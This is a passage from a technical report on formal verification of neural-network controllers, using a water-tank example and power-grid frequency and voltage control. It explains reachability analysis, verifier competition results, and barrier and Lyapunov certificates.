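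Rounding had also created a problem for the competition's referees. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions within a small tolerance. The tank property "the command stays below 1.00005", for instance, is true because the maximum command is 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, any level from 1 to 2 metres counts as a counterexample, so the referees could accept both a proof of the property and a counterexample to it.

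In 2026 the organisers changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly in the stated region, and the referees run the network themselves with fixed software. If the output breaks the property without any allowance, the counterexample is accepted and tools that claimed a proof lose points. If the output breaks it only with an allowance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none.

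The results seem to contain such a case. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 properties, α,β-CROWN gave 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, PyRAT found 17 counterexamples, and neither received a penalty. Because 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, at least one property must have both an accepted proof and an accepted counterexample. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, the new rule makes decisions repeatable but doesn't settle what is true at the boundary, since the reference computer rounds too. If a wrong label at the boundary would be dangerous on a real plant, a sensible remedy is to require the "safe" score to win by more than the largest rounding error.

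### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are ordinary software and have bugs. The referees counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none in the main track. Agate is an early prototype, and its author attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug.

These counts could be too low. When tools disagree, the tool claiming a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If a tool claims to have proved a false property and no competitor finds a counterexample, it earns 10 points. Two benchmarks are meant to catch such errors. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. α,β-CROWN's single error occurred on the second.

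One error and 3,164 correct answers give an error rate of about 0.03 percent. That rate doesn't apply directly to a pump controller, because the benchmark was designed to provoke mistakes. A proof from such a tool still leaves some doubt that a controller is free of the fault, but it justifies far more confidence than a few thousand hours of testing, provided that the region and the property are right.

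Running two verifiers helps if they fail independently, but they may not. SuperSimple, for instance, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in the library could cause errors in both. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such simple check for a claim that no counterexample exists, unless the verifier also outputs a proof that a smaller, separate program can confirm. Several research groups are working on such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring them in the competition as a long-term goal.

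## Bounding what the controller and the plant do together over time

A plant can drift into a dangerous state even if a verifier has proved that each command is acceptable on its own. Suppose a tank controller runs the pump at half power whatever the level. In any single hour, the level then falls by at most 0.2 metres or rises by at most 0.3. These changes are small, but with a new pump and a demand that stays at 0.2, the level rises by 0.3 metres every hour, and a tank that starts at 3 metres passes the 5-metre limit in the seventh hour. The trained policy also runs the pump at half power when the level is 3 metres, but it does better because it turns the pump down as the level rises. A proof has to follow the closed loop through several steps to take account of that.

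### Reachable sets

The reachable set at step t contains every state that the closed loop could be in at that moment. If X(0) is the set of starting states and W the set of allowed disturbances, then

X(t+1) = all values of f(x, π(x), w) with x in X(t) and w in W

The closed loop is safe over a horizon of T steps if X(0) through X(T) all lie inside the safe set. Some tasks also require the plant to reach a goal within the horizon.

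Exact reachable sets usually have complicated shapes, so programs compute larger, simpler sets that are certain to contain them. If the larger sets stay inside the safe set, so do the exact ones. If a larger set extends outside it, the result is inconclusive.

Each step of the computation begins with a set of possible states. The program uses the methods for single networks to enclose all the commands the network could give for those states. It then passes the states and commands through the plant model, adds the disturbances, and encloses the result in a simple shape, which becomes the starting set for the next step.

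If the tank starts at a level between 2.9 and 3.1 metres, the policy 2 − 0.5h gives commands between 0.45 and 0.55, so the pump adds between 0.36 and 0.55 metres, depending on wear. The lowest possible level an hour later is 2.9 + 0.36 − 0.6 = 2.66 metres, and the highest is 3.1 + 0.55 − 0.2 = 3.45 metres. The middle column below shows the results of repeating this calculation for four hours.

| Hour | Level and command treated as independent | Dependence kept |
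|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 to 3.1 m | 2.9 to 3.1 m |
| 1 | 2.66 to 3.45 m | 2.74 to 3.35 m |
| 2 | 2.28 to 3.92 m | 2.64 to 3.48 m |
| 3 | 1.71 to 4.58 m | 2.59 to 3.54 m |
| 4 | 1.11 to 5.38 m | 2.55 to 3.57 m |

The overflow warning in hour 4 is false. The calculation combines the highest tank level with the strongest command, although the policy gives its strongest command at the lowest level. The tank could reach 5.38 metres only if the pump ran at full power when the level was 4.58 metres, but the policy has already stopped the pump by that level.

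The right-hand column avoids this by putting the policy into the level equation before taking any limits:

h(t+1) = (1 − 0.5θ)h(t) + 2θ − d(t)

Between 2 and 4 metres, the next level rises with h and θ. The exact upper limit therefore comes from the highest level, the strongest pump and the lowest demand, and the exact lower limit comes from the opposite case.

### How over-estimates accumulate

With θ fixed at 1, the growth is easy to follow. If the set of possible levels is s metres wide, the set of commands is half as wide, and demand adds another 0.4 metres of uncertainty. The width one hour later is

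s + 0.5s + 0.4 = 1.5s + 0.4 if the calculation ignores the dependence

s − 0.5s + 0.4 = 0.5s + 0.4 if it keeps it

The policy halves any difference in level every hour. The cruder calculation treats this correction as extra uncertainty, so in that calculation the difference grows by half every hour. Starting from a width of 0.2 metres, it gives widths of 0.7, 1.45 and 2.58 metres over the next three hours, and the width would keep growing exponentially if the command weren't limited to between 0 and 1. The true width never exceeds 0.8 metres.

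Splitting the starting set into small pieces helps little here, because even from a single known level, demand alone widens the set to 0.4 metres in the first hour, and the cruder calculation then enlarges it. Splitting the set again every hour does help. With pieces 5 centimetres wide, the cruder calculation adds 5 centimetres to the width each hour, while the policy halves the excess from earlier hours, so the total excess stays below 10 centimetres. This takes about 16 pieces for one tank. A plant with 12 state variables, each split into 16 pieces, would have about 280 trillion boxes.

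Plants with several variables have another source of error, called the wrapping effect. Suppose each step rotates the state, a point in a plane, by 45 degrees, as a simple oscillation might. A square of possible states keeps its size as it turns, but the smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide, and the next step has to start from that box. After eight steps, the computed box is 16 times as wide as the real square, which is back where it began.

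Because each step can add error, a controller that acts more often may be harder to verify over the same period. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out that this is awkward because control engineers generally expect faster control to perform better. They cite earlier work on an aircraft taxiing controller in which raising the control frequency shrank the region that could be proved safe. An engineer might therefore slow the controller down to get a proof and make the plant perform worse as a result.

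### Ways to keep the dependence

One remedy is to label each source of uncertainty and carry the labels through the calculation. A zonotope is a set described in this way. If the starting level of the tank is 3 + 0.1a, where a can be anything from −1 to 1, then the command is 0.5 − 0.05a, with the same a. With θ = 1, adding them gives 3.5 + 0.05a, so half of the uncertainty cancels. Zonotopes can also rotate, which avoids the wrapping effect in the example above.

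Ordinary zonotopes are less suited to products. If the pump's effectiveness is 0.9 + 0.1c, multiplying it by the command produces a term in a × c. An ordinary zonotope has to replace that term with an unrelated label, which puts the first hour's upper limit at 3.36 metres. A polynomial zonotope keeps the product and gets the exact 3.35. A centimetre is unimportant here, but in plants with many products the bounds lose precision at every step. Polynomial zonotopes require more bookkeeping, because new disturbances and approximations add labels. A program eventually has to merge some of them, which discards part of the dependence again.

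A Taylor model uses a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For angles up to 0.5 radians, for instance, x − x³/6 differs from the sine of x by less than 0.0003. Adding terms makes the interval smaller but the computation slower, and the interval can still grow from step to step.

Mixed-integer programming can represent the whole loop as one problem, with a copy of the network and the plant for every step. This keeps the dependence, but the number of cases is still exponential. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) try to avoid that exponential number in *Closing the Loop*, a paper unrelated to the wind-power study of the same name. Their program, CLIPPER, bounds the plant's nonlinear equations above and below with linear functions, so it can propagate linear bounds through the network and plant together. When the bounds are too loose, it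 splits the problem at a neuron or at the state in any step.

In one comparison with an equal number of pieces, splitting states along the way gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting set. CLIPPER never split a neuron on the standard benchmarks. Only seven of the 500 neurons in its unicycle controller were undecided in the first pass. Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the plant equations, so a faster network verifier alone would have helped little.

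Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe states, computing a value for every state that shows whether the worst disturbances could force a failure from there within the time horizon. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) argues that this is less conservative than enclosing the reachable states in simple shapes and propagating those shapes forward in time. But the usual solvers put a grid over the state space, so each added variable multiplies the computation.

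### What the tools have proved

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for programs that verify control systems, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of five tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant, NNV uses star sets, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. In most benchmarks, the plant moves continuously while the controller updates its command at fixed time intervals.

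Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and two mixed-integer tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, on 12 instances from nine of these systems. They replaced each continuous plant with a step-by-step version using forward Euler integration, which keeps the rate of change fixed at its starting value throughout each step. Some properties that hold for the continuous plant fail for this version.

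| Task | State variables | Proved for the 2025 competition by | Proved for the step-by-step plant by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps its distance | 6 | all five tools | all except CROWN-Reach |
| Cart on a spring stays in a box | 4 | all except immrax | all except CROWN-Reach |
| Cart reaches a goal (two controllers) | 4 | all five tools | property false |
| Unicycle reaches a goal | 4 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | CLIPPER, CORA, OvertPoly, OVERTVerify |
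| Pendulum stays within an angle | 2 | all except immrax | property false |
| Rotating body avoids a region | 6 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | CLIPPER, CROWN-Reach, immrax |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | CORA, CROWN-Reach | CLIPPER, CORA |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | all five tools | CLIPPER, CORA |
| Quadrotor reaches a height | 12 | CORA, CROWN-Reach | none |
| Spacecraft docking stays below a speed limit | 4 | none | none |
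| Airplane stays within limits | 12 | property false | property false |

Akinwande and colleagues count 10 of 12 instances as solved by CLIPPER, eight by CORA, seven by immrax and four by each of the others. These totals include four false properties, for which a tool only had to compute a reachable set. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties, one more than the older CORA. CORA was faster on three of the five that both proved. CROWN-Reach's poor result is probably weak evidence about the method, because the researchers had to alter its code to handle discrete-time plants.

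The number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. The docking plant has four variables and linear equations, yet no tool proved it safe for the full range of starting speeds. JuliaReach could prove the property after halving that range. Simulations of the plant look stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". For the 12-variable quadrotor, CORA needed 30 seconds, while CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes.

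The way a controller is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but one learned from sets of uncertain states instead of single points. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2 seconds and the other in 423 seconds.

Whether a property holds can depend on how time is modeled. Four tools proved the pendulum property with commands held constant between updates. In the same competition, immrax modeled the controller as reacting continuously, and the property failed. It also fails when the plant is modeled in discrete time steps. A proof for one of these versions is of little use if the installed controller behaves like another.

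Forward Euler can be badly wrong when steps are long. The CLIPPER paper gives a time step of one second for the cart that has to stay within 2 units of the centre. A cart starting at 0.65 with a velocity of −0.65 would be at about 0, −1.3 and −2.7 after the first three steps, exceeding the limit on the third. The controller can't prevent this, because in the equations it changes the velocity by at most 0.1 a step. Yet the paper reports that five tools proved the cart stays within the limit, so the published description and the reported proof cannot both be right.

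The 2026 competition kept the same 12 benchmarks, and four of the five tools returned (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The stable list is good for comparing tools, but it contains no water, heating or power system.

### From twelve variables to a grid

A common simplified model of a power grid gives each generator two state variables, the angle and the speed of its rotor. Twelve variables are therefore enough for six generators, but a grid with 50 needs at least 100, not counting voltage regulators, turbine governors, solar inverters or the protection relays that mattered so much in Spain. Methods that divide up the state space could not handle many more variables with twice the computing power. In the 2026 verification competition, tools checked some power-flow networks with hundreds of inputs, but only for a single pass with no plant attached.

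Horizons are also short. The longest in the CLIPPER tests is 50 steps, which would be just over four hours for a grid controller that acts every five minutes and about two days for the water tank.

A small waterworks is a more realistic candidate. With a dozen tanks, there are only a dozen levels to track, the equations are close to linear, and an hourly controller needs only 24 steps to cover a day. On a large grid, the best target is probably one local loop, with the rest of the grid treated as a disturbance. The bounds on that disturbance have to cover everything the rest of the grid might do, and wide bounds can make the proof fail.

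### What no program can decide

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that, with no limit on the number of steps, no program can decide in every case whether a loop of a neural-network controller and a plant reaches a given set of states. This holds even when the plant's next state equals the controller's command, the loop starts from a single state, and the network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights.

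The proof turns the loop into a computer whose state consists of a line number and two counters. On each pass, the network carries out one instruction: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. ReLU neurons can do all of this exactly. The loop then reaches the state "stop" only if the program halts, and it has long been known that no general method can decide whether programs of this kind halt.

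This machine needs counters that can grow without limit, but a water level is bounded. However, Schilling and Zimmermann cite an older result by Siegelmann and Sontag that the problem is undecidable even when neuron outputs are capped at 1. That result depends on numbers with unlimited digits, which real computers don't have. The theorem rules out a universal verifier, but a particular tank controller may still have a simple proof.

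For some plants, including those that switch between several linear rules, the problem is semi-decidable. A program that checks one step after another will eventually find any violation, but it may search forever if the loop is safe. If the plant is piecewise linear, fixing the horizon ensures that the search can end, because the unrolled loop is then a larger network. Reachability for a single ReLU network is NP-complete, so the time needed may still grow exponentially. With θ fixed, unrolling the tank's loop over 50 hours gives a network with 100 ReLU neurons for the controller alone.

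### What the proof assumes

A reachability proof depends on the plant model, the range of disturbances and the horizon. Suppose the water company widens the demand range to 0.9 metres an hour to allow for a burst main. With a worn pump and a starting level of 2.9 metres, the lowest possible level is 1.10 metres after 12 hours and 0.998 metres after 13. A proof with a 12-hour horizon succeeds, even though the tank can fall below its limit an hour later. If repairs always take less than 12 hours, that proof may be enough. Otherwise the company needs a longer horizon or one of the methods without a time limit.

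Measurement errors can enter the calculation as another disturbance. Lin and colleagues combine the controller with the program that estimates the state, and let a bounded estimation error take its worst value at every moment. If the tank's level sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the exact range after one hour widens from 2.74–3.35 metres to 2.70–3.40 metres.

### When the plant model is learned

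Many plants have no accurate equations, so engineers fit a model to records of their operation. If the model's prediction of the next state is never off by more than ε, the program can treat the error as one more disturbance. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues handle the controller in a similar way, replacing the network with simple linear rules, each valid in a small region, and adding enough uncertainty to cover the difference between the rules and the network.

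The effect of ε depends on the closed loop. If one step multiplies the difference between two nearby states by at most L, the extra error after T steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

For the tank between 2 and 4 metres, L is at most 0.6, so a model error of 5 centimetres an hour never adds more than 12.5 centimetres to either limit. If L were 1, the same error could add as much as 2.5 metres over 50 steps. If L were 1.1, it could add as much as 58 metres, making the bound useless. A controller that strongly corrects deviations can tolerate a rough model, provided the calculation keeps the dependence between state and command.

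The bound ε also has to hold everywhere in the reachable set, which is unknown until it is computed. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues face the same circular problem with their linear rules. They guess a region from simulations, add a margin, compute the reachable set and check that it stays inside the region. If it doesn't, they enlarge the region and try again. This works for a network because a verifier can check the error over the whole region. For the real plant, the error can be checked only against measurements, which may be sparse or missing in exactly the states that matter.

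An error bound for a learned plant model is usually a statistical claim. If conformal prediction gives a margin that holds with 99 percent probability at each step, the chance that at least one error exceeds the margin over 50 steps could be as high as 50 percent. To bring that chance down to 1 percent, each step may fail with a probability of only 0.02 percent, which takes about 5,000 past cases instead of 99. An operator could also take the largest error in each complete 50-step run and compute one margin from those errors, which requires at least 99 comparable runs.

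Either way, the past cases have to resemble the states that the new controller will produce. If operators have kept the tank near 3 metres for ten years, their records contain almost no data on how the pump behaves at 1.5 metres. A model that is accurate over a single step may also be inaccurate over many, as the learned models from Drayton Valley showed.

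## Proving stability and safety for unlimited time

A reachability proof covers a fixed number of steps, but a waterworks has to run for decades. Certificates remove this limit. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every plant state, chosen so that checking one step of the closed loop is enough to prove a property of all later steps. Barrier certificates prove that the plant never enters an unsafe state, and Lyapunov functions prove that it settles at an equilibrium.

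### A range the tank never leaves

The water tank has a proof of this kind that fits in two lines. Let the pump's effectiveness θ and the demand d change every hour within their usual ranges, 0.8 to 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.6. Between 2 and 4 metres, the next level is (1 − 0.5θ)h + 2θ − d, and, as in the previous section, only the two extreme cases matter. For a range of 2.5 to 3.6 metres, they are

highest next level: 0.5 × 3.6 + 2 − 0.2 = 3.6

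lowest next level: 0.6 × 2.5 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 2.5

A level that starts in this range is still in it an hour later, and the same argument applies to every later hour. This makes the range an invariant set. The exact reachable sets in the previous section were approaching the same limits, and the set spanned 2.55 to 3.57 metres after four hours.

The whole safe set, from 1 to 5 metres, is also invariant. Below 2 metres, the pump runs at full power and the level rises by 0.2 to 0.8 metres an hour. Above 4 metres, the pump is off and the level falls by 0.2 to 0.6 metres an hour. If the level is between 2 and 4 metres, the next level is between 2.2 and 3.8 metres.

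A safe set isn't necessarily invariant, because a system can start inside it and later leave. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, distinguish states that meet the limits now from states that keep meeting them under a given policy. Under the half-power controller from the previous section, a level of 4.9 metres is safe now but can rise to 5.2 metres in an hour.

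Sometimes no invariant set exists. For example, if a main can stay burst indefinitely, a worn pump can't keep up with the leak at any setting, so the 12-hour proof from the previous section is about the best guarantee available.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant set with a function B. In discrete time, the conditions are

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x

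if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ 0 for every allowed disturbance w

The plant starts where B is zero or negative, and the third condition keeps it there. The second condition makes B positive at every unsafe state, so the plant never reaches one. For the tank, B(h) = (h − 3)² − 4 works because it is zero or negative exactly when the level is between 1 and 5 metres. Some papers reverse the sign of B.

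A barrier certificate doesn't prove that the plant settles. A tank whose level swung between 1.1 and 4.9 metres forever would satisfy all three conditions, even though the swings would wear out its pump. Kushwaha and Biron therefore treat barriers as proof that the plant respects its constraints and Lyapunov functions as proof that it is stable (*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, 2026). Engineers also use barriers to correct commands during operation.

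### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V measures how far the plant is from a resting state x*, often as a kind of energy. For a closed loop without disturbances, V has to be continuous and satisfy

V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other state x

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every other state x

If θ is 1 and demand is always 0.5, a tank at level h moves to 0.5h + 1.5 after an hour, so its distance from 3 metres halves every hour. The function V(h) = (h − 3)² therefore falls to a quarter of its value every hour. If the tank starts at 4 metres, V goes from 1 to 0.25 to 0.0625, and the level approaches 3 metres.

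With a worn pump, θ = 0.8, the next level is 0.6h + 1.1, and the tank settles at 2.75 metres. The old function no longer proves stability, because it rises from 0 at 3 metres to 0.01 an hour later, at 2.9 metres. But (h − 2.75)² falls to 36 percent of its value each hour, so the system is still stable, although it settles 25 centimetres below its target. Readers of a stability proof should check which resting state it refers to.

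If demand keeps changing, the tank has no resting level, and V can't fall to zero. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use a weaker condition for plants with bounded disturbances. V only has to decrease while the plant is outside a small region around the target, which proves that the plant ends up near the target and stays there. The tank's level ends up in, or arbitrarily close to, the range from 2.5 to 3.6 metres.

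### The region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the resting state. Checking that V falls throughout a box of states does not prove that the whole box belongs to this region, because the plant could leave the box while V is falling, and the check does not cover states outside it.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) gives a proof that closes this gap. The proof uses a larger box around the first that contains every state the plant could reach from the first box in one step. Let c be the smallest value of V in the band between the two boxes. From any state in the first box with V below c, the plant moves to a state with lower V, which must also be in the first box because V is at least c everywhere in the band. The plant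 therefore stays in the first box and converges if it starts there with V below c.

This argument can leave out much of the checked range. Suppose an engineer has checked the tank with θ = 1 and a demand of 0.5, but only between 2.5 and 4 metres. In a band around this range, V is smallest just below 2.5 metres, where it is 0.25, so the proof covers only levels between 2.5 and 3.5 metres. It doesn't cover a tank that starts at 4 metres, even though that tank also stays within the checked range and converges.

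### How to find a certificate

For a linear plant with a linear controller, V can be a quadratic function, and a computer finds its coefficients with standard linear algebra. For plants with polynomial equations, the computer can search for a V such that both V(x) and the decrease V(x) − V(next x) are sums of squares and therefore can't be negative. In the tank with θ = 1, the decrease is 0.75(h − 3)², which is a square.

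Searching for sums of squares is a convex problem, but for polynomials of degree four in n variables, it involves a matrix with (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 rows, which is 91 for 12 variables and 5,151 for 100. Some nonnegative polynomials aren't sums of squares, and a ReLU network isn't a polynomial. Wei and colleagues trace computational methods back to the 1950s and say that constructing Lyapunov functions automatically for general nonlinear plants is still an open question.

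Many researchers now train a neural network to serve as V, usually together with the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do this in three phases. They first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one, because training both networks from random weights often fails. They then train V on sampled states, penalising each state by

max(0, V(next x) − V(x) + δ)

where δ is a margin by which V should fall. In the third phase, they train both networks together. Every ten rounds, a search moves sampled states towards the places where V rises most and adds any violations it finds to the training data. Finally, a verifier divides the region into cells and uses mixed-integer programming to bound the largest change in V over each cell. If a cell fails, its counterexample goes into the training data and the third phase starts again.

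### Why samples are not enough

Without the verifier, checking a certificate at sampled states doesn't prove that it holds between them. Suppose θ is 1, demand is 0.5, and an engineer checks the tank every 10 centimetres. The network matches the usual policy except in a narrow band around 3.45 metres, where it runs the pump at half power. V falls at every sampled level, including 3.9 metres. But a tank that starts at 3.9 metres drops to 3.45 metres in the first hour and stays there indefinitely, because at half power the pump replaces exactly what the town uses.

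Samples can support a proof if the function's slope between them is bounded. For the original tank policy, the hourly change in V is −0.75(h − 3)², and the slope of this function is at most 1.5 between 2 and 4 metres. With samples 10 centimetres apart, every level is within 5 centimetres of a sample, so the change in V is at most 0.075 higher than at that sample. If V falls by more than 0.075 at a sample, it therefore also falls at every level within 5 centimetres. About 20 samples are enough to show that V falls at every level in this range more than 35 centimetres from the target. With six state variables, the same spacing requires 64 million samples.

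Near the target, the decrease in V shrinks towards zero and becomes smaller than the margin. The same problem affects verifiers, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target. Their computation therefore shows that the plant gets close to its resting state, but not that it converges to it. The exclusion may not matter for a pump, but it leaves a gap between the theorem and what the program checked.

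One way to fill the gap is to analyse the region near the target separately, using the plant's linear approximation. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for an iron ball held up by a magnet, a system with three state variables, and uses the solver dReal to check the conditions farther out.

### What these searches have certified

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested two small systems, an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables. The controllers have 177 parameters and the neural certificates about 330. In the table, PLNet is a network whose output always lies between two quadratic functions, so V is positive without any check. The second certificate is a convex network plus a small term that grows with distance from the target. Areas are in the units of the state variables and averaged over five training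 runs. After certifying the training box, the program tried to extend the proof outwards without retraining.

| Certificate | Pendulum: area in box | Pendulum: extended area | Pendulum: total time | Vehicle: area in box | Vehicle: extended area | Vehicle: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 259 s | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Convex network | 50 | 256 | 239 s | 8.7 | 13.0 | 107 s |
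| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 243 s | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 s |
| Plain quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 159 s | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |

The best certificate covers only 23 percent of the pendulum's training box, which has an area of 576, and 38 percent of the vehicle's, which has an area of 36. PLNet did clearly better than the other networks. But the plain quadratic, which engineers have used for decades, came second on the pendulum and had by far the largest extended region for the vehicle, in half the time. The pendulum is also easy to control, since its motor is about eight times as strong as the greatest pull of gravity.

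Larger gains come from choosing the training data better. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the cart-pole task, where a cart balances a pole. The region of attraction they found took up less than 1 percent of the training domain, so random samples almost never land in it. Their method picks states on both sides of its current estimate of the region's boundary and enlarges the training domain as training goes on. They report regions 5 to 150,000 times as large by volume as those of earlier methods. They also extended the verifier α,β-CROWN to continuous-time plants, where V has to fall at every instant, and it ran 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal.

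Even so, Li and colleagues could formally verify only systems with up to six state variables. The disturbance-tolerant method of Wei and colleagues works for plants such as a planar quadrotor and a robot arm, but it can't yet handle large networked systems. Kushwaha and Biron likewise say the main barrier to scaling is plants that are high-dimensional or whose state the controller can't fully observe, and both are usually true of a grid.

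### Building stability into the controller

The alternative is to restrict the controller so that every network the training could produce is stable. Cui (2024), in *Structured Control and Learning for Sustainable Power Systems*, a University of Washington thesis, does this for frequency control. The controllers run on inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. At each bus, the frequency deviation ω from its nominal value follows

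M × (rate of change of ω) = p − Dω − u(ω) − (power flowing to neighbouring buses)

where M is the inertia of the generators, p the net power supplied at the bus, D the natural damping, and u the power that the controller takes away. The flows depend on the sines of the differences in voltage angle between buses.

Cui's theorem says that the grid is stable if the command u at every bus never decreases as the local frequency deviation rises. The Lyapunov function is essentially the energy in the rotating generators and the lines. If ω* is the deviation at which the grid comes to rest, this energy changes at the rate

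−(sum over buses of D(ω − ω*)²) − (sum over buses of (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*)))

The first sum can't be negative. If u rises with ω, then ω − ω* and u(ω) − u(ω*) have the same sign, so the second sum can't be negative either, and the energy never grows. A small extra term in V makes it fall even when the frequencies agree but the angles are still wrong. The argument doesn't depend on the values of M and D or on the layout of the grid.

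A ReLU network can satisfy the condition by design. For positive deviations, Cui uses

u(ω) = q₁ReLU(ω) + q₂ReLU(ω − b₂) + q₃ReLU(ω − b₃) + …

with the thresholds b in increasing order. As ω passes each threshold, another neuron becomes active, and the slope is the sum of all the weights q active so far. If every such sum is zero or positive, u never decreases. A mirror image handles negative deviations. Training is then free to choose any weights that obey this rule, and each retrained version is stable without a new proof.

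Cui tested the controllers in simulation on a 39-bus, ten-generator model of the New England grid. An unrestricted network also appeared to train well, since its cost levelled off, but it made the grid oscillate violently in testing. The restricted network was stable, and its average cost was about 11 percent lower than that of the best linear controller.

This grid has about 20 state variables, two per generator. That is more than three times as many as the largest system Li and colleagues verified, and the theorem would apply equally to a thousand generators. The proof is easier here because engineers already know an energy function for the grid. An agent that switches lines, as in the RL2Grid benchmark, has no comparably simple rule to follow.

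### What the frequency theorem assumes

Cui states that the region of attraction includes every state in which the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees, whatever their frequencies. This region seems too large, because two generators that start at very different speeds will exceed the 90-degree limit before damping slows them, even though the energy falls while the angles stay within it. The level-set argument of Ledesma Martin and Pauli would give a smaller region that excludes such states.

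The theorem also assumes that lines have no resistance, that voltages are constant and that reactive power can be ignored, so it doesn't cover the rising voltages behind the Iberian blackout. The simulations used a more detailed generator model than the proof, which is encouraging, but the proof doesn't extend to that model.

Stability also doesn't limit how far the frequency drops before it recovers. Cui's training penalises the largest deviation, but the theorem sets no bound on it. The frequency of a provably stable grid could still drop low enough to trigger load shedding. Ruling that out would require a barrier certificate or a bound computed from V.

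Like the tank with the worn pump, the grid may settle away from its target. Cui's second design adds a response to the accumulated frequency error, and this response also never decreases as that error grows. Under the same grid assumptions, the frequency provably returns to exactly its nominal value if it starts close enough. If neighbouring buses exchange information about their costs, they also share the work at the lowest total cost.

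### What line resistance costs

Ignoring resistance is reasonable for high-voltage transmission lines but not for the lines that serve a neighbourhood. The usual energy function doesn't work with resistance. For such networks, Cui instead models an inverter at each bus that steers the voltage angle towards a setpoint, and proves a property of each bus and line separately. The network is stable if the inverters provide enough damping, meaning they pull the angles towards their setpoints strongly enough.

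For two identical buses joined by one line, Cui's condition works out to

damping > g² tan φ / (2b cos φ)

where φ is the largest angle difference that the proof should cover. The conductance g is zero for a line without resistance, and b is the line's susceptance, which determines how much power an angle difference drives through it. With g = 0, any positive damping is enough for every angle below 90 degrees. With g = b, covering 45 degrees requires damping of 0.71b, and covering 60 degrees requires 1.73b, more than twice as much. The guarantee now also depends on the properties of the lines, which the frequency theorem does not need.

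On a simulated 123-node feeder, the voltage angles settled when the damping met Cui's condition and diverged in a test with lower damping. This part of the thesis uses simple linear controllers, so the result doesn't yet provide a neural controller for lines with resistance.

### Voltage control in discrete steps

Cui's voltage controllers are neural networks that act in steps, each adjusting the reactive power at its own bus. For a single bus, the voltage deviation v follows

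v(t+1) = v(t) − x × u(v(t))

where x measures how strongly reactive power affects the voltage. If u has slope k, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − xk. It shrinks if k is between 0 and 2/x, and grows if k is larger, because the controller overcorrects. The tank would behave the same way. With θ = 1, a policy with a slope of 2.5 instead of 0.5 would turn a small deviation into one 1.5 times as large on the other side. A controller that acts in steps therefore needs an upper limit on its slope as well as the right direction.

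With many buses, x becomes a matrix X, and the slope limits k₁, k₂ and so on have to satisfy

diag(k₁, k₂, …) < 2X⁻¹

in the matrix sense, meaning that the difference between the two sides has only positive eigenvalues. Cui proves stability near the target voltage under this condition. The same limit for every bus can be needlessly strict. In Cui's small example with two controlled buses, it comes to about 2.0 for each. Choosing the limits separately to make their product as large as possible gives about 7.3 and 1.5, which leaves the training more room. On a simulated 33-bus feeder, networks with separate limits had an average cost of 0.36, compared with 0.38 with a common limit and 0.44 for the best linear controller. Networks without a limit were unstable.

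Calculating these limits requires X, which Cui assumes the operator can estimate from smart-meter records. If the estimate of x for a single bus is half the true value, the calculation allows slopes up to twice the real limit. Keeping every slope below half its calculated limit would guard against an error of that size. Cui envisages sending new limits to the buses about once a day, but switching a line changes X immediately.

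## Overriding unsafe commands during operation

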